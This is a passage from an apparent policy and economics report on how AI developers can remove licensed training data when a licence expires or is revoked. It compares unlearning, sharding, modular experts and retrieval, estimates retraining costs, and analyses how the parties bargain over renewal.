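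This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, because the other models never saw the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deletion was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting every shard from a model that had already learned from other images cut that loss to about two points, but nobody can then withdraw those other images. The speed-up also disappears when the number of withdrawals reaches about three times the number of shards, because nearly every shard then needs rebuilding.

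A developer can reduce retraining by grouping the data most likely to be withdrawn. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for a company whose users in some countries were more likely to withdraw, and put those users' data together. A developer with expiring licences can plan more precisely because it knows the dates in advance. It could put everything that expires in 2029 in one shard, with the data that expires earliest in the last slices. It can't do this with revocable licences, because it doesn't know when they will be revoked.

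Revocations can also weaken the guarantee of exact deletion. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that sharding gives exact deletion only if the choice of what to withdraw doesn't depend on what the published model has revealed. Often it will, since a songwriter may withdraw because the model produced one of their songs. Such requests depend partly on the random choices made in training, so the models left after many of them can differ from models trained afresh. The paper demonstrated a working attack on this weakness using small image datasets. It also gave a remedy, which is to add enough random noise to the system's answers that they reveal little about those random choices. Licences that simply expire avoid the problem, because an expiry date fixed in advance can't depend on what the model later does.

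Sharding suits large language models poorly, because a model trained on a twentieth of the data is much weaker and every answer requires running all twenty models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that sharding is rarely practical for them. Slicing is more promising. A developer could pretrain on data that nobody can withdraw, save the weights, and add the licensed archives last. When a licence ended, the developer would return to the saved weights and repeat only the final stage, without that archive. According to another survey, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most methods that prepare for deletion concentrate on such later training. None of these methods helps with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

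### Approximate unlearning

For a finished model, the cheap option is to adjust the existing weights. In the simplest method, the developer runs the archive through the model again and adjusts the weights to make each correct next word less likely, while training on other text to preserve everything else the model learned. More refined methods scramble the model's internal signals when it processes the targeted material.

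Most of these methods need the data they are supposed to remove. A developer that has already deleted the archive can't use them, and one that starts on January 1, 2030 would be using the archive for more training after its permission has run out. The contract would have to allow this, or the developer would have to finish the removal before the licence ended.

Removal methods are getting better at preserving the rest of the model. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) locate the parts of the network that matter most for a targeted ability and change only those. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer hazards, their method cut one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and kept 95.8 percent of its general performance. Guessing would score about 25 percent. Plain backwards training cut the score to 39.8 percent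 but kept only 87.4 percent of general performance. Das and Roy acknowledge that enough further training partly restores the ability.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much knowledge can return after unlearning. The researchers applied nine unlearning methods to Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 83.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions. The best method lowered the score to 44.1 percent, but an ordinary round of fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it back to 78.3. Most of this 34-point recovery must have come from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights, rather than from the fine-tuning teaching the material again, because a model from which the researchers had physically cut out the relevant parts rose by only about 10 points with the same fine-tuning.

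Some material can be recovered from a model without fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. Yoon and colleagues add that compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also bring material back. A developer that hosts its own model can keep attackers away from the weights, but it will routinely compress and fine-tune the model itself, and could easily restore the farming archive by accident.

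The tests also make the methods look more effective than they are. Measuring exact or approximate deletion requires comparison with a model trained without the data. The TOFU benchmark includes such a model, but Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU without it and only checked whether the model failed to give the original answer. MUSE makes the comparison for privacy leaks but not for its scores on memorised text. WMDP can't make it because it targets an area of knowledge rather than a set of files. If a test rewards any failure to answer correctly, a model that refuses every question about farming gets a perfect score. A model trained without the archive would still answer most of those questions, so the refusals are evidence that the data has been blocked rather than removed.

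Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing a model from reproducing licensed articles is enough for some purposes. It may satisfy a publisher worried only about readers getting its articles for free. It will not satisfy a publisher that wants the developer to need a renewal, because a model that never reproduces the articles could still be much better at diagnosing sick cattle than it would have been without training on them.

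### Output filters

A filter checks each question or answer and blocks the ones that match a rule, without changing the model's weights. For example, it can block any answer that shares a long run of words with the archive. A developer can install one in an afternoon, and it doesn't make the model worse on other subjects. It's a sensible way to enforce a limit on word-for-word copying like the one in the HarperCollins deal.

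An output filter is not evidence that the licensed data has been removed, because the model itself has not changed. Bogen and colleagues doubt that filters can give full legal compliance even for outputs, because no rule can cover everything people will ask for or do with the answers. A filter for exact wording misses close paraphrases, and one broad enough to catch them will block innocent answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. To recognise the archive's text, the developer also has to keep the text or a digital fingerprint of it, which may breach a duty to delete.

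### FlexOlmo

A developer that expects to remove licensed data later can keep it separate from the start. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, is the most fully developed attempt at this. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (*FLEXOLMO*, 2025) designed it for organisations that can't hand over their data at all, but they also had expiring usage rights in mind.

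It builds on a common design called a mixture of experts. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the words of a passage to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token further. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward networks (the experts) and a small router that chooses which of them handle each token. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, so any expert may contain traces of any of the data.

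FlexOlmo trains them apart:

1. A coordinator trains an ordinary model on public data that nobody is expected to withdraw.
2. Each data owner downloads that model and adds a second copy of its feed-forward networks. The owner trains only this copy on its own data, on its own machines. The attention parts and the original networks stay frozen.
3. The owner also produces a routing vector, a list of numbers that describes its data. It begins as the average of the numerical summaries of a sample of documents, and training then adjusts it.
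4. The coordinator collects the experts and stacks their routing vectors to form the router. The owners never send any documents.

Freezing the public model is what allows the parts to fit together. Each expert learns to work alongside the same fixed partner, and so works tolerably well with other experts it has never met. For each token, the router compares the token's internal representation with every routing vector and picks the best matches. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

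*output = sum over the chosen experts of (router weight × expert's output)*

The operator removes an owner's data by deleting one expert and one routing vector, without retraining. The remaining parts are the same as if that owner had never joined.

#### The experiments

The public model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The researchers then acted as seven data owners, with collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion for any one token.

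The public model averaged 42.4 across 31 tests, and FlexOlmo averaged 52.4. The headline figure is a 41 percent improvement, but these averages give about 24 percent. Most of the gain came in areas where the public model scored very low, with mathematics rising from 8.2 to 48.5 and coding from 1.1 to 17.2. The best rival method for combining separately trained models averaged 47.6.

In a smaller trial with three owners, the researchers also trained a conventional mixture of experts on all the data at once. With the same computing budget, it scored 46.3, against FlexOlmo's 47.8. With twice the budget, enough to train on as much data as FlexOlmo, it scored 51.5. That 3.7-point lead over FlexOlmo is a rough measure of the performance lost by keeping the data separable. FlexOlmo's score fell to 38.8 when its experts were trained without the frozen partner.

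Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on anything else. A publisher would hope for this result, because the developer loses the benefit of the publisher's archive when the licence ends, while customers who use the model for other things barely notice.

The researchers also tried to extract training text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations per document. The mathematics expert on its own reproduced 1.6 percent of the documents almost exactly, and the combined model 0.7 percent. The public model, which was not trained on these documents, reproduced 0.1 percent, presumably because some openings have only one likely continuation. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method that sets a mathematical limit on how much a model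 can reveal about any single document.

#### What it leaves unsolved

The biggest obstacle for an owner like the farming weekly is that its archive is too small. At 40,000 words an issue, sixty years come to about 125 million words, and training would have to repeat them some 300 times to reach 50 billion tokens. Repetition makes a model memorise its training data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately trained a model 100 times over on a small dataset, they could extract 60 percent of the data. Several farming publishers could share an expert, but then somebody would have to retrain it whenever one of them left. *FlexMoRE* (2026) adapts FlexOlmo to accept much smaller experts next to full-sized ones, which would presumably suit small archives better.

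The guarantee applies only to an owner's whole collection, so if one contributor to the weekly withdraws a single article, the publisher has to retrain its expert. The guarantee also does not cover copies of the archive's articles that were already in the public web text.

The best-scoring version of FlexOlmo also retains traces of an owner who leaves. Its optional last step adjusts all the routing vectors together, using public documents chosen for their resemblance to each owner's private ones, so the remaining owners' vectors still reflect the departed owner's presence. Strict deletion requires repeating this step or skipping it, and skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3. *MetaMoE* (2026), a later design, blends the routing vector with public data because FlexOlmo's version exposes the average of the private documents.

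An operator that switches an expert off still has the file and can switch the expert on again. The publisher depends on the operator, and everyone else who has a copy, to delete it.

### Removable experts since FlexOlmo

Commercial models go through a lot of training after pretraining to become useful assistants, which FlexOlmo did not cover. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to extend FlexOlmo to this stage and found that freezing the shared parts seriously harmed the model. An assistant has to change how it behaves as well as what it knows, and this involves the attention parts. So they let each expert's training alter the shared parts, averaged the altered versions, and trained the router on a small sample from every domain. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the merged model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of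 a model retrained on everything.

The averaging puts a little of every owner's data into parts that everyone uses, so deleting an expert no longer removes all of its owner's data. But a developer that had kept each expert's separately trained version could average again without the departing one and retrain the router, which takes little compute. The group's own figures suggest that this would work. Adding the safety expert raised the model's safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and barely changed its scores on mathematics, code and tool use.

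Many commercial models are mixtures of experts, but deleting a single expert is unlikely to remove a publisher's data. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that in widely used models the material to be forgotten activates several experts. *EMO* (2026) reports that ordinary models of this type break down when they run on a subset of their experts, while the EMO model, which was trained to be modular from the start, performs much better. However, EMO's experts specialise by subject, so deleting those for farming, for example, would also remove what the model had learned about farming from sources the licence doesn't cover.

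Jin and colleagues developed REX, a method for making an existing model more separable. It adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Text on the targeted subject can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones, which gradually lose information about the subject. The developer then removes the new experts. On Qwen3.5, the biology score fell to 32.4 percent. The fine-tuning that had undone the best conventional method raised it only to 42.8 percent.

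That is a large improvement, and it works on models not designed for removal. The deletion is inexact, though, because some of the knowledge stays in the old experts and in shared parts that the method never touches, so the researchers finish with a round of conventional unlearning. They also targeted hazardous subjects, which are easier to tell apart from general text than one farming magazine is from another.

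### Retrieval from a store

The developer can also leave the archive out of training and use it only for retrieval. Ginart and colleagues call the general principle laziness, meaning that a system delays computation until it receives a question. Deleting a record from the store then takes effect immediately in every later answer.

This method uses more computing for every question, since the system has to search the store and process longer prompts. The developer also gets less from the archive. A model can look up what the weekly wrote about a disease in 1974, but it won't become better at reasoning about crops in general, as it might after training on sixty years of reports.

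Deleting licensed articles from a retrieval database can still leave copies elsewhere. Retrieved passages end up in cached answers and conversation logs, and developers may use those logs as training data. A retrieval licence therefore needs to ban training on both the articles and the logs. Otherwise, the archive could enter the model's weights while the parties believe it is only in the database.

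### What passes through derived models

The same kind of leak affects even full retraining. In 2029 the main model, trained on the archive, writes ten million words of farming advice. In 2030 the developer deletes the archive and trains a replacement from random weights on all its remaining data, including the advice. This meets the formal definition of exact deletion, because the new training set contains none of the archive's files. But the new model has still learned from text that the old one could write only because it was trained on the archive.

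Exact deletion depends on what the parties list for deletion. If the list includes text written by the old model, retraining removes both the licensed data and that text. The developer can only draw up such a list if it has recorded which model produced which text, and it would need to start keeping these records in 2027.

Yoon and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission. The model may never repeat any of the solutions, but it gets better at mathematics. They propose testing it on new problems and comparing it with a model that never had the solutions. For the archive, the test would use new farming questions and a comparison model trained on neither the archive nor the advice. Few developers will train a large model just for this comparison, so they would have to settle for a smaller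 model or an earlier checkpoint.

The farm adviser, which the developer distilled from the main model, has its own weights, so replacing the main model does not change it. The developer also cannot recall advice that customers have posted online, which other companies may collect for training. The archive also influences later models if the developer used it to choose other data, as FlexOlmo's optional step does when it picks public documents that resemble private ones. A contract can reasonably cover the outputs and models that the developer controls, but not everything that anyone learned from them.

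### Matching methods to end-of-term rules

The three weakest end-of-term rules restrict what the developer does next, so the developer can usually comply without altering a trained model. The choice of method matters most when the developer must remove the data's influence. Under immediate withdrawal, the method also determines how much of the service must stop. The table covers only the model itself, so derived models and synthetic text need separate treatment.

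| Method | No new training, deletion of files, no new derived models | Removal at the next release | Immediate withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Compatible | Yes | The whole model stops until a clean one is ready |
| Sharded training | Compatible | Yes, with a weaker guarantee if owners withdraw because of what the model reveals | Only the affected shards stop |
| Approximate unlearning | Only if it finishes before the licence ends, since it usually needs the files | Only if the contract accepts an approximation | The whole model stops |
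| Output filter | Compatible, unless the filter keeps the licensed text | No | The whole model stops |
| Separately trained experts | Compatible, if the developer deletes the expert too | Yes, if the shared parts and router are free of the data | Only the owner's expert stops |
| Retrieval from a store | Compatible, if the developer also clears caches and logs | Nothing to remove from the weights | Only access to the owner's documents stops |

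## What a revocation costs and when it can be folded into routine retraining

When a licence requires removal, the surest way to comply is to train the model again without the data. The cost depends mainly on timing. A developer that was about to train a replacement anyway loses little more than the data, while one that released its model last month could lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The price of one training run

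Developers measure a training run in operations, the additions and multiplications their chips perform. A large run takes about 10^26 of them. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic figure is 4 × 10^14.

*chip-hours = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million*

The run costs $139 million at $2 an hour, but that rate is now too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, which raises the cost to $205 million. Six weeks earlier, customers were paying $2.74 while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $190 million at the price customers paid and $245 million at the advertised price.

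Newer chips save time but not necessarily money. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 at the same kind of arithmetic, so the run would need 31 million chip-hours and cost $294 million at $9.52 an hour. Large developers often own their chips or rent them on long contracts, and probably pay less than any of these prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, so prices may fall.

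For many current models, 10^26 operations is an overestimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. A run a third of that size would cost $68 million. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Anthropic has clarified that his figures include training after pretraining. One reply points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost $615 million.

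Licensing data can cost more than training on it. A developer that licensed 100,000 books at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 each would pay $500 million, enough for more than two training runs at $205 million. For a single book, though, a run costs 41,000 times the licence fee. The gap is wider still for music, since Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found independent tracks selling for between €0.30 and €2. Any developer would therefore avoid retraining a large model to remove one book or song if it could.

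### The rest of the bill

Compute is the easiest cost to estimate, but it may not be the largest:

*cost of removal = training + tuning + safety testing + customer migration + lost quality + lost revenue − anything the developer was going to spend anyway*

Tuning used to be a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Developers now spend much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. If pretraining accounts for 70 percent of the $205 million, it costs $143 million and the later stages cost $62 million, excluding pay for the people who write and check the exercises.

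The developer already knows which training recipe works, so it doesn't have to repeat the research that led to it, including the failed experiments. It may have to regenerate some synthetic data if the contract also covers text that the old model wrote.

Safety tests need repeating because the old results apply only to the old weights. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that four Claude models entered later training together and finished with misalignment scores ranging from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the most capable, where lower is better. Those models differed far more than two versions of one model trained with and without a farming archive would, but a developer still can't assume that the new version will behave like the old one.

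Customers will want to test the replacement model themselves. A bank that has spent months checking how the old model handles complaints, for example, may ask the developer to pay for testing the new one.

The largest cost can be lost revenue. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month after running costs, and the developer has to withdraw it immediately. With 25,000 H100s, training a replacement without the revoked data takes about four months, and testing and release take two more. If the developer keeps half the earnings because customers accept an older model in the meantime, it loses $300 million.

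The table adds this up for the farming weekly, whose archive is worth about $1.3 million a year to the developer. Only the chip price is a market price, and the other amounts are assumptions chosen to show the proportions.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, including tuning | 10^26 operations on H100s at $2.95 an hour | $205 million |
| Staff and contractors for tuning | Fixed sum | $20 million |
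| Safety testing | Fixed sum | $10 million |
| Customer migration | 2,000 business customers at $10,000 each | $20 million |
| Lost revenue | Half of $100 million a month for six months | $300 million |
| Lost quality | The archive's value to the developer | $1.3 million a year |

Immediate withdrawal therefore costs about $555 million. The cost falls to $255 million if the developer can keep selling the old model until the clean one is ready. Either sum far exceeds the archive's value of $1.3 million a year, and that gap gives the publisher bargaining power.

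More chips would shorten the interruption. With 100,000, training would take one month instead of four and use the same number of chip-hours, which would avoid almost $150 million in lost revenue. But the developer would have to take those chips from its next model, because it doesn't keep 100,000 idle in case a publisher revokes its licence.

### Why the date matters so much

A developer that replaces its model every 18 months would pay for the next training run, tuning and tests anyway. If the licence ends on the day of the replacement, the developer only has to leave the archive out of the new training set. The extra cost is then the $1.3 million a year that the archive was worth, and the developer stops paying the licence fee.

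This works only if the developer knows before the new training run begins, about six months before release, whether the licence will be renewed. The contract should require both sides to decide on renewal by then.

If the owner revokes the licence a month after release, 17 months of the model's life remain. Falling back on the older model for that time would cost the developer $850 million, so it would do better to retrain for $555 million. With three months left, it would do better to wait for the planned replacement and lose $150 million. Emergency retraining is worthwhile only if more than about 11 months remain. With less time left, a short grace period would save the developer a lot of money at little cost to the owner.

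### One, three and five years

Commercial models are retired quickly. Anthropic's list of retired models shows that Claude 3 Opus was available through its API for 22 months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 16 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 12. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. An 18-month lifespan is therefore a reasonable assumption, though perhaps slightly too long.

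Suppose a developer licenses the 100,000 books from January 1, 2027. It spends six months training and testing a model, releases it in July, and replaces it every 18 months after that. The contract requires the developer to withdraw any model trained on the books as soon as the licence expires. Since the developer knows the date, it can have a version trained without the books ready by then. This costs $255 million, or nothing extra if a planned replacement can serve as that version. Neither figure includes the cost of lost quality.

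| Term | Models trained on the books | Life left in the current model at expiry | Extra cost | Extra cost per year of licence | Last day on sale if removal can wait for the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 12 months | $255 million | $255 million | January 1, 2029 |
| Three years | 2 | 6 months | $255 million | $85 million | July 1, 2030 |
| Five years | 3 | None | None | None | January 1, 2032 |

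The one-year licence is nearly useless for pretraining under this rule. The developer spends six months training and testing, then gets six months of sales before it needs another model. If removal can wait for the next release, the same licence gives the developer 18 months of sales, but the books' owners wait a year after expiry for their books to be removed.

The five-year term does well here partly because it happens to end on a release date. A three-year term would do equally well if it started when the first model went on sale rather than at signing, because it would then end in July 2030, when the third model replaced the second. A term measured in releases may suit both sides better than one measured in years, as long as the contract also sets a final date.

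Release dates can slip. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A six-week delay would cost the developer in this example $75 million if its contract required withdrawal on a fixed day. If the contract instead required removal at the next release, the data's owner would have to wait out the delay.

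Revocation is harder to plan for. If the books' owners could revoke the licence without notice and did so on January 1, 2032, the developer would have just finished a new model trained on the books. Its last model without them would be more than five years old, so few customers would accept it as a substitute. This fallback gets worse the longer a revocable licence runs.

A retired model isn't necessarily deleted. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. There are decent reasons for the promise, but it would conflict with a licence that required Anthropic to destroy old weights.

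### Withdrawals in yearly batches

A developer with a large collection of revocable licences would face withdrawals continually. If authors withdrew one percent of the 100,000 books each year, the developer would receive about three notices a day. Retraining separately for each notice would cost more than $200 billion a year in compute, and no run would finish before the next notice arrived.

A developer can make revocations manageable by collecting a year's notices and leaving all 1,000 books out of a single training run. If that run is an extra one, it costs $255,000 per revoked book, or 51 times the licence income from each book. If the run was already planned, the developer loses only the value of 1,000 books in a collection of 100,000, which is probably a couple of million dollars a year at the price it paid.

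The retraining run costs the same for 1,000 withdrawals as for 50,000. A scandal that made half the authors leave at once would make the model much worse, but would not by itself require more computing.

Folding withdrawals into scheduled retraining makes authors wait. With a yearly cut-off on January 1 and a clean model six months later, an author who withdraws on December 31 waits six months, one who withdraws on January 2 waits 18, and the average wait is a year. If the developer removed withdrawn work only at its regular 18-month releases, the longest wait would be two years. Promising yearly removal on that release cycle would require at least one extra training run every three years, which averages about $85 million a year.

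Licence records are quick to check by comparison. *Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype registry that links each model to its training datasets and their licences. Before each training run, software checks whether every licence is still valid and flags any that need renewing. Looking up a model's datasets took about 1.5 seconds, and looking up their licences took about 3 seconds. The design assumes that each dataset has a single, identifiable owner, which is true of a novel but not of a web forum. It also depends on developers registering every dataset they use.

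Batching revocations until the next routine retraining works for an author who doesn't want to contribute to future models. But someone whose medical history a chatbot is repeating to strangers needs an output filter straight away, whatever happens at the next training run.

### How fast the computing bill falls

A model that costs $205 million to train in 2027 should cost much less to reproduce in 2030, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a score on a single scale of capability. They then used families of Llama models, each trained with the same recipe at different sizes, to measure how much extra computing raises the score. Whatever improvement remained among leading models,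 they attributed to better methods:

*yearly efficiency gain = exp(yearly rise in score at fixed compute ÷ rise in score per unit of log compute) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6*

At a sixfold gain each year, the cost of the $205 million run falls to $34 million after one year, $5.7 million after two and less than $1 million after three. But the sixfold estimate is shaky, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because the Llama families give different results for how much computing helps. One family implies a gain of fourfold a year and another implies twentyfold.

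Other evidence at least supports a rapid fall in the cost of reaching a given capability. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. An older forecast by CNAS, an American think tank, had this cost falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including cheaper hardware. The cost of reproducing an old model may fall more slowly than the headline rate, because many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones, and some make small runs worse (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Reproducing the old model would be a small run, less than a hundredth of the original size after three years of sixfold annual gains.

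The other costs don't fall with the cost of compute. The developer still has to test the new model and help customers move to it, and better algorithms can't recover facts that appeared only in the licensed archive. In the earlier example, compute makes up $205 million of the $255 million bill for an orderly replacement. Three years later, compute would cost under $1 million, but the remaining $50 million would hardly have changed.

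Most customers in 2030 won't want a model that is only as good as the best one of 2027, so the developer has to train a current model to keep them. The falling cost of old capabilities doesn't make that cheap. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any run. If so, the price of a competitive run might stop rising, but it wouldn't fall sharply.

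The gains help most with models that are no longer at the frontier, such as the farm adviser from the weekly's licence. If farmers are happy with its advice, the developer can rebuild it cheaply from clean data a few years later. An owner should therefore find it easier to get their data removed from an old model than from a new one, though removal may matter less by then.

### When the next release keeps the old base

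Developers can fold removal into routine retraining only if they routinely retrain the base model, meaning the model that comes out of pretraining. They may often not do this, since a new release can be an old base model with new tuning.

Recent disclosures suggest that developers commonly built several releases on the same base model, at least until 2025. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published pretraining losses for OpenAI's models, and Kaplan followed with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, although they were released over eight months and their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, while their scores on the same index rose from 127 to 149.

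Three separate pretraining runs would be unlikely to produce such closely matching losses, so the match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models shared weights. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi (2026) draws the broader conclusion that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This is weaker evidence of reuse than the matching losses, because OpenAI could still have trained new base models that were cheaper or faster but didn't predict text much better.

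Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. Sixty years of crop reports in a reused base would therefore still be there after a new round of tuning. If the three Sonnet models did share a base, it stayed on sale for 20 months, even though none of the three lasted longer than 16. If a contract required removal "at the next release", the developer might release a new version without removing the reports from the base.

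Revocation also costs more when the planned release would have reused the old base model. The developer would have paid for tuning, testing and migration anyway, but removing the data adds the cost of pretraining, which is $143 million in the earlier example. If the developer had used the licensed data only in the last tenth of pretraining and saved the weights beforehand, it would repeat only that tenth, for about $14 million.

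The pattern may have changed in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's also fell quickly, from 0.250 for Claude Fable 5 in June to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. More pretraining should give developers more opportunities to leave out expired data.

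But a new release need not be trained from random weights. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, guesses that both companies are continuing to pretrain existing base models, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training. If Nesov is right, loss can fall with every release while everything the first version learned carries over. Outsiders can't tell from a loss curve whether a model was trained from scratch, so the contract has to require a base model trained without the revoked data.

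Safety policy could also prolong the reuse of base models. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan objects that such limits would push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. If developers also kept each base model for longer, data owners would wait longer for a new one trained without their revoked data.

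### What Suno and Udio agreed to replace

The music generators Suno and Udio are the closest real examples of developers replacing models to satisfy rights holders. The major record companies sued both in 2024. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November, and agreed to build a licensed platform. Suno also promised Warner that month that it would retire its old models.

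These were only promises to replace models. In January 2026, Music Business Worldwide's *Udio strikes AI licensing deal with Merlin* (2026) still described Udio's licensed platform as a plan. The announcements also leave open whether the new models would start from random weights or from the old ones.

The most visible damage to the products came from restrictions on output, not from retraining, and customers noticed it well before any new model arrived. Udio switched off downloads when it settled with Universal, then reopened them for 48 hours after users protested about losing access to their own songs. It could keep running its existing service during the transition, but songs had to stay inside it. Suno said that free users would lose downloads when its licensed models launched, and that most paying users would have a monthly download limit.

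Retraining may itself make a model worse, because a licensed model can learn only from the music its developer has licensed. Udio's deal with Merlin, whose independent labels account for 15 percent of global recorded music sales, covered only the members that chose to take part. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when that deal was signed, so a fully licensed Suno model would have lacked two of the three biggest catalogues.

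Both companies had trained without a licence, so the labels could have made immediate withdrawal a condition of settling. Universal and Warner instead let the old services run until the replacements were ready, and limited downloads in the meantime to protect themselves.

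## Bargaining over renewal once the model has been trained

A developer that would have to spend $255 million to remove an archive worth $1.3 million a year would pay a great deal to renew the licence instead. The publisher can therefore ask for far more in 2030 than in 2027, when the developer could still train its model without the archive. Economists call this hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it can't recover.

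### The economics of hold-up

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) explain hold-up with a printing press. Its owner installs the press for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 of fixed costs and $1,500 of running costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to switch.

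The owner of a printing press can also hold up the newspaper publisher that uses it. A publisher that can't find another press by tonight will pay extra if the owner reports a breakdown or unusually high maintenance costs, and the publisher will struggle to prove in court that the report was false.

Oliver Williamson set out the conditions for this kind of problem in 1971. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains that simple contracts usually work well when each side's investment is useful to many partners. They work less well when an investment is specific to one relationship, because the two sides then depend on each other. The contract can't fully protect them, since people have limited foresight and every complex contract has gaps.

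A model trained on a licensed archive is a highly relationship-specific investment. If the licence requires the developer to withdraw the model at expiry, the developer can't sell the model to anyone without the publisher's permission, and it can't remove the archive from the weights. The publisher can still license its archive to other developers, so it has much less to lose if the relationship ends.

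Hold-up is also possible when a licence can be revoked only for breach. Klein and colleagues note that even an illegal threat can work if the delay during a lawsuit is costly enough. A developer that would lose $50 million a month while its model was off the market might pay a publisher to drop a weak allegation of breach.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, ask who should hold the rights that a contract leaves out. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of books, then discovers that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention extra runs, the owner of the press decides whether to print them, and can charge for agreeing. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides renegotiate without cost, so the extra run happens no matter who owns the press. Ownership affects how they divide the profit, and the division they expect affects how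 much each invests beforehand.

On this view, an inflated renewal fee is wasteful only if a developer, expecting to pay it, leaves useful data out of training. How much control contributors should have also depends on whose investment is still to come. The farming weekly has already written its sixty years of articles, so a strong right of withdrawal won't lead to more of them, but it may well deter the developer from training on them. The case for more control is stronger when contributors still have to produce the data, as news agencies and people recording their voices do.

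### The most a developer would pay to renew

Suppose the model earns the developer M with the archive in it. If the developer renews at price P, it keeps M − P. If it refuses, it loses the archive's value, V, and has to pay the cost of removal, C, which leaves M − V − C. It therefore renews as long as P is no more than C + V:

*highest renewal price = cost of removal + value lost with the data*

C is the least the developer must spend to comply with the end-of-term rule, beyond what it would have spent anyway. Before training, C is zero, so the developer would pay at most V, or less if it could lawfully use the data for free. That free alternative no longer helps once the developer has agreed by contract to remove the data.

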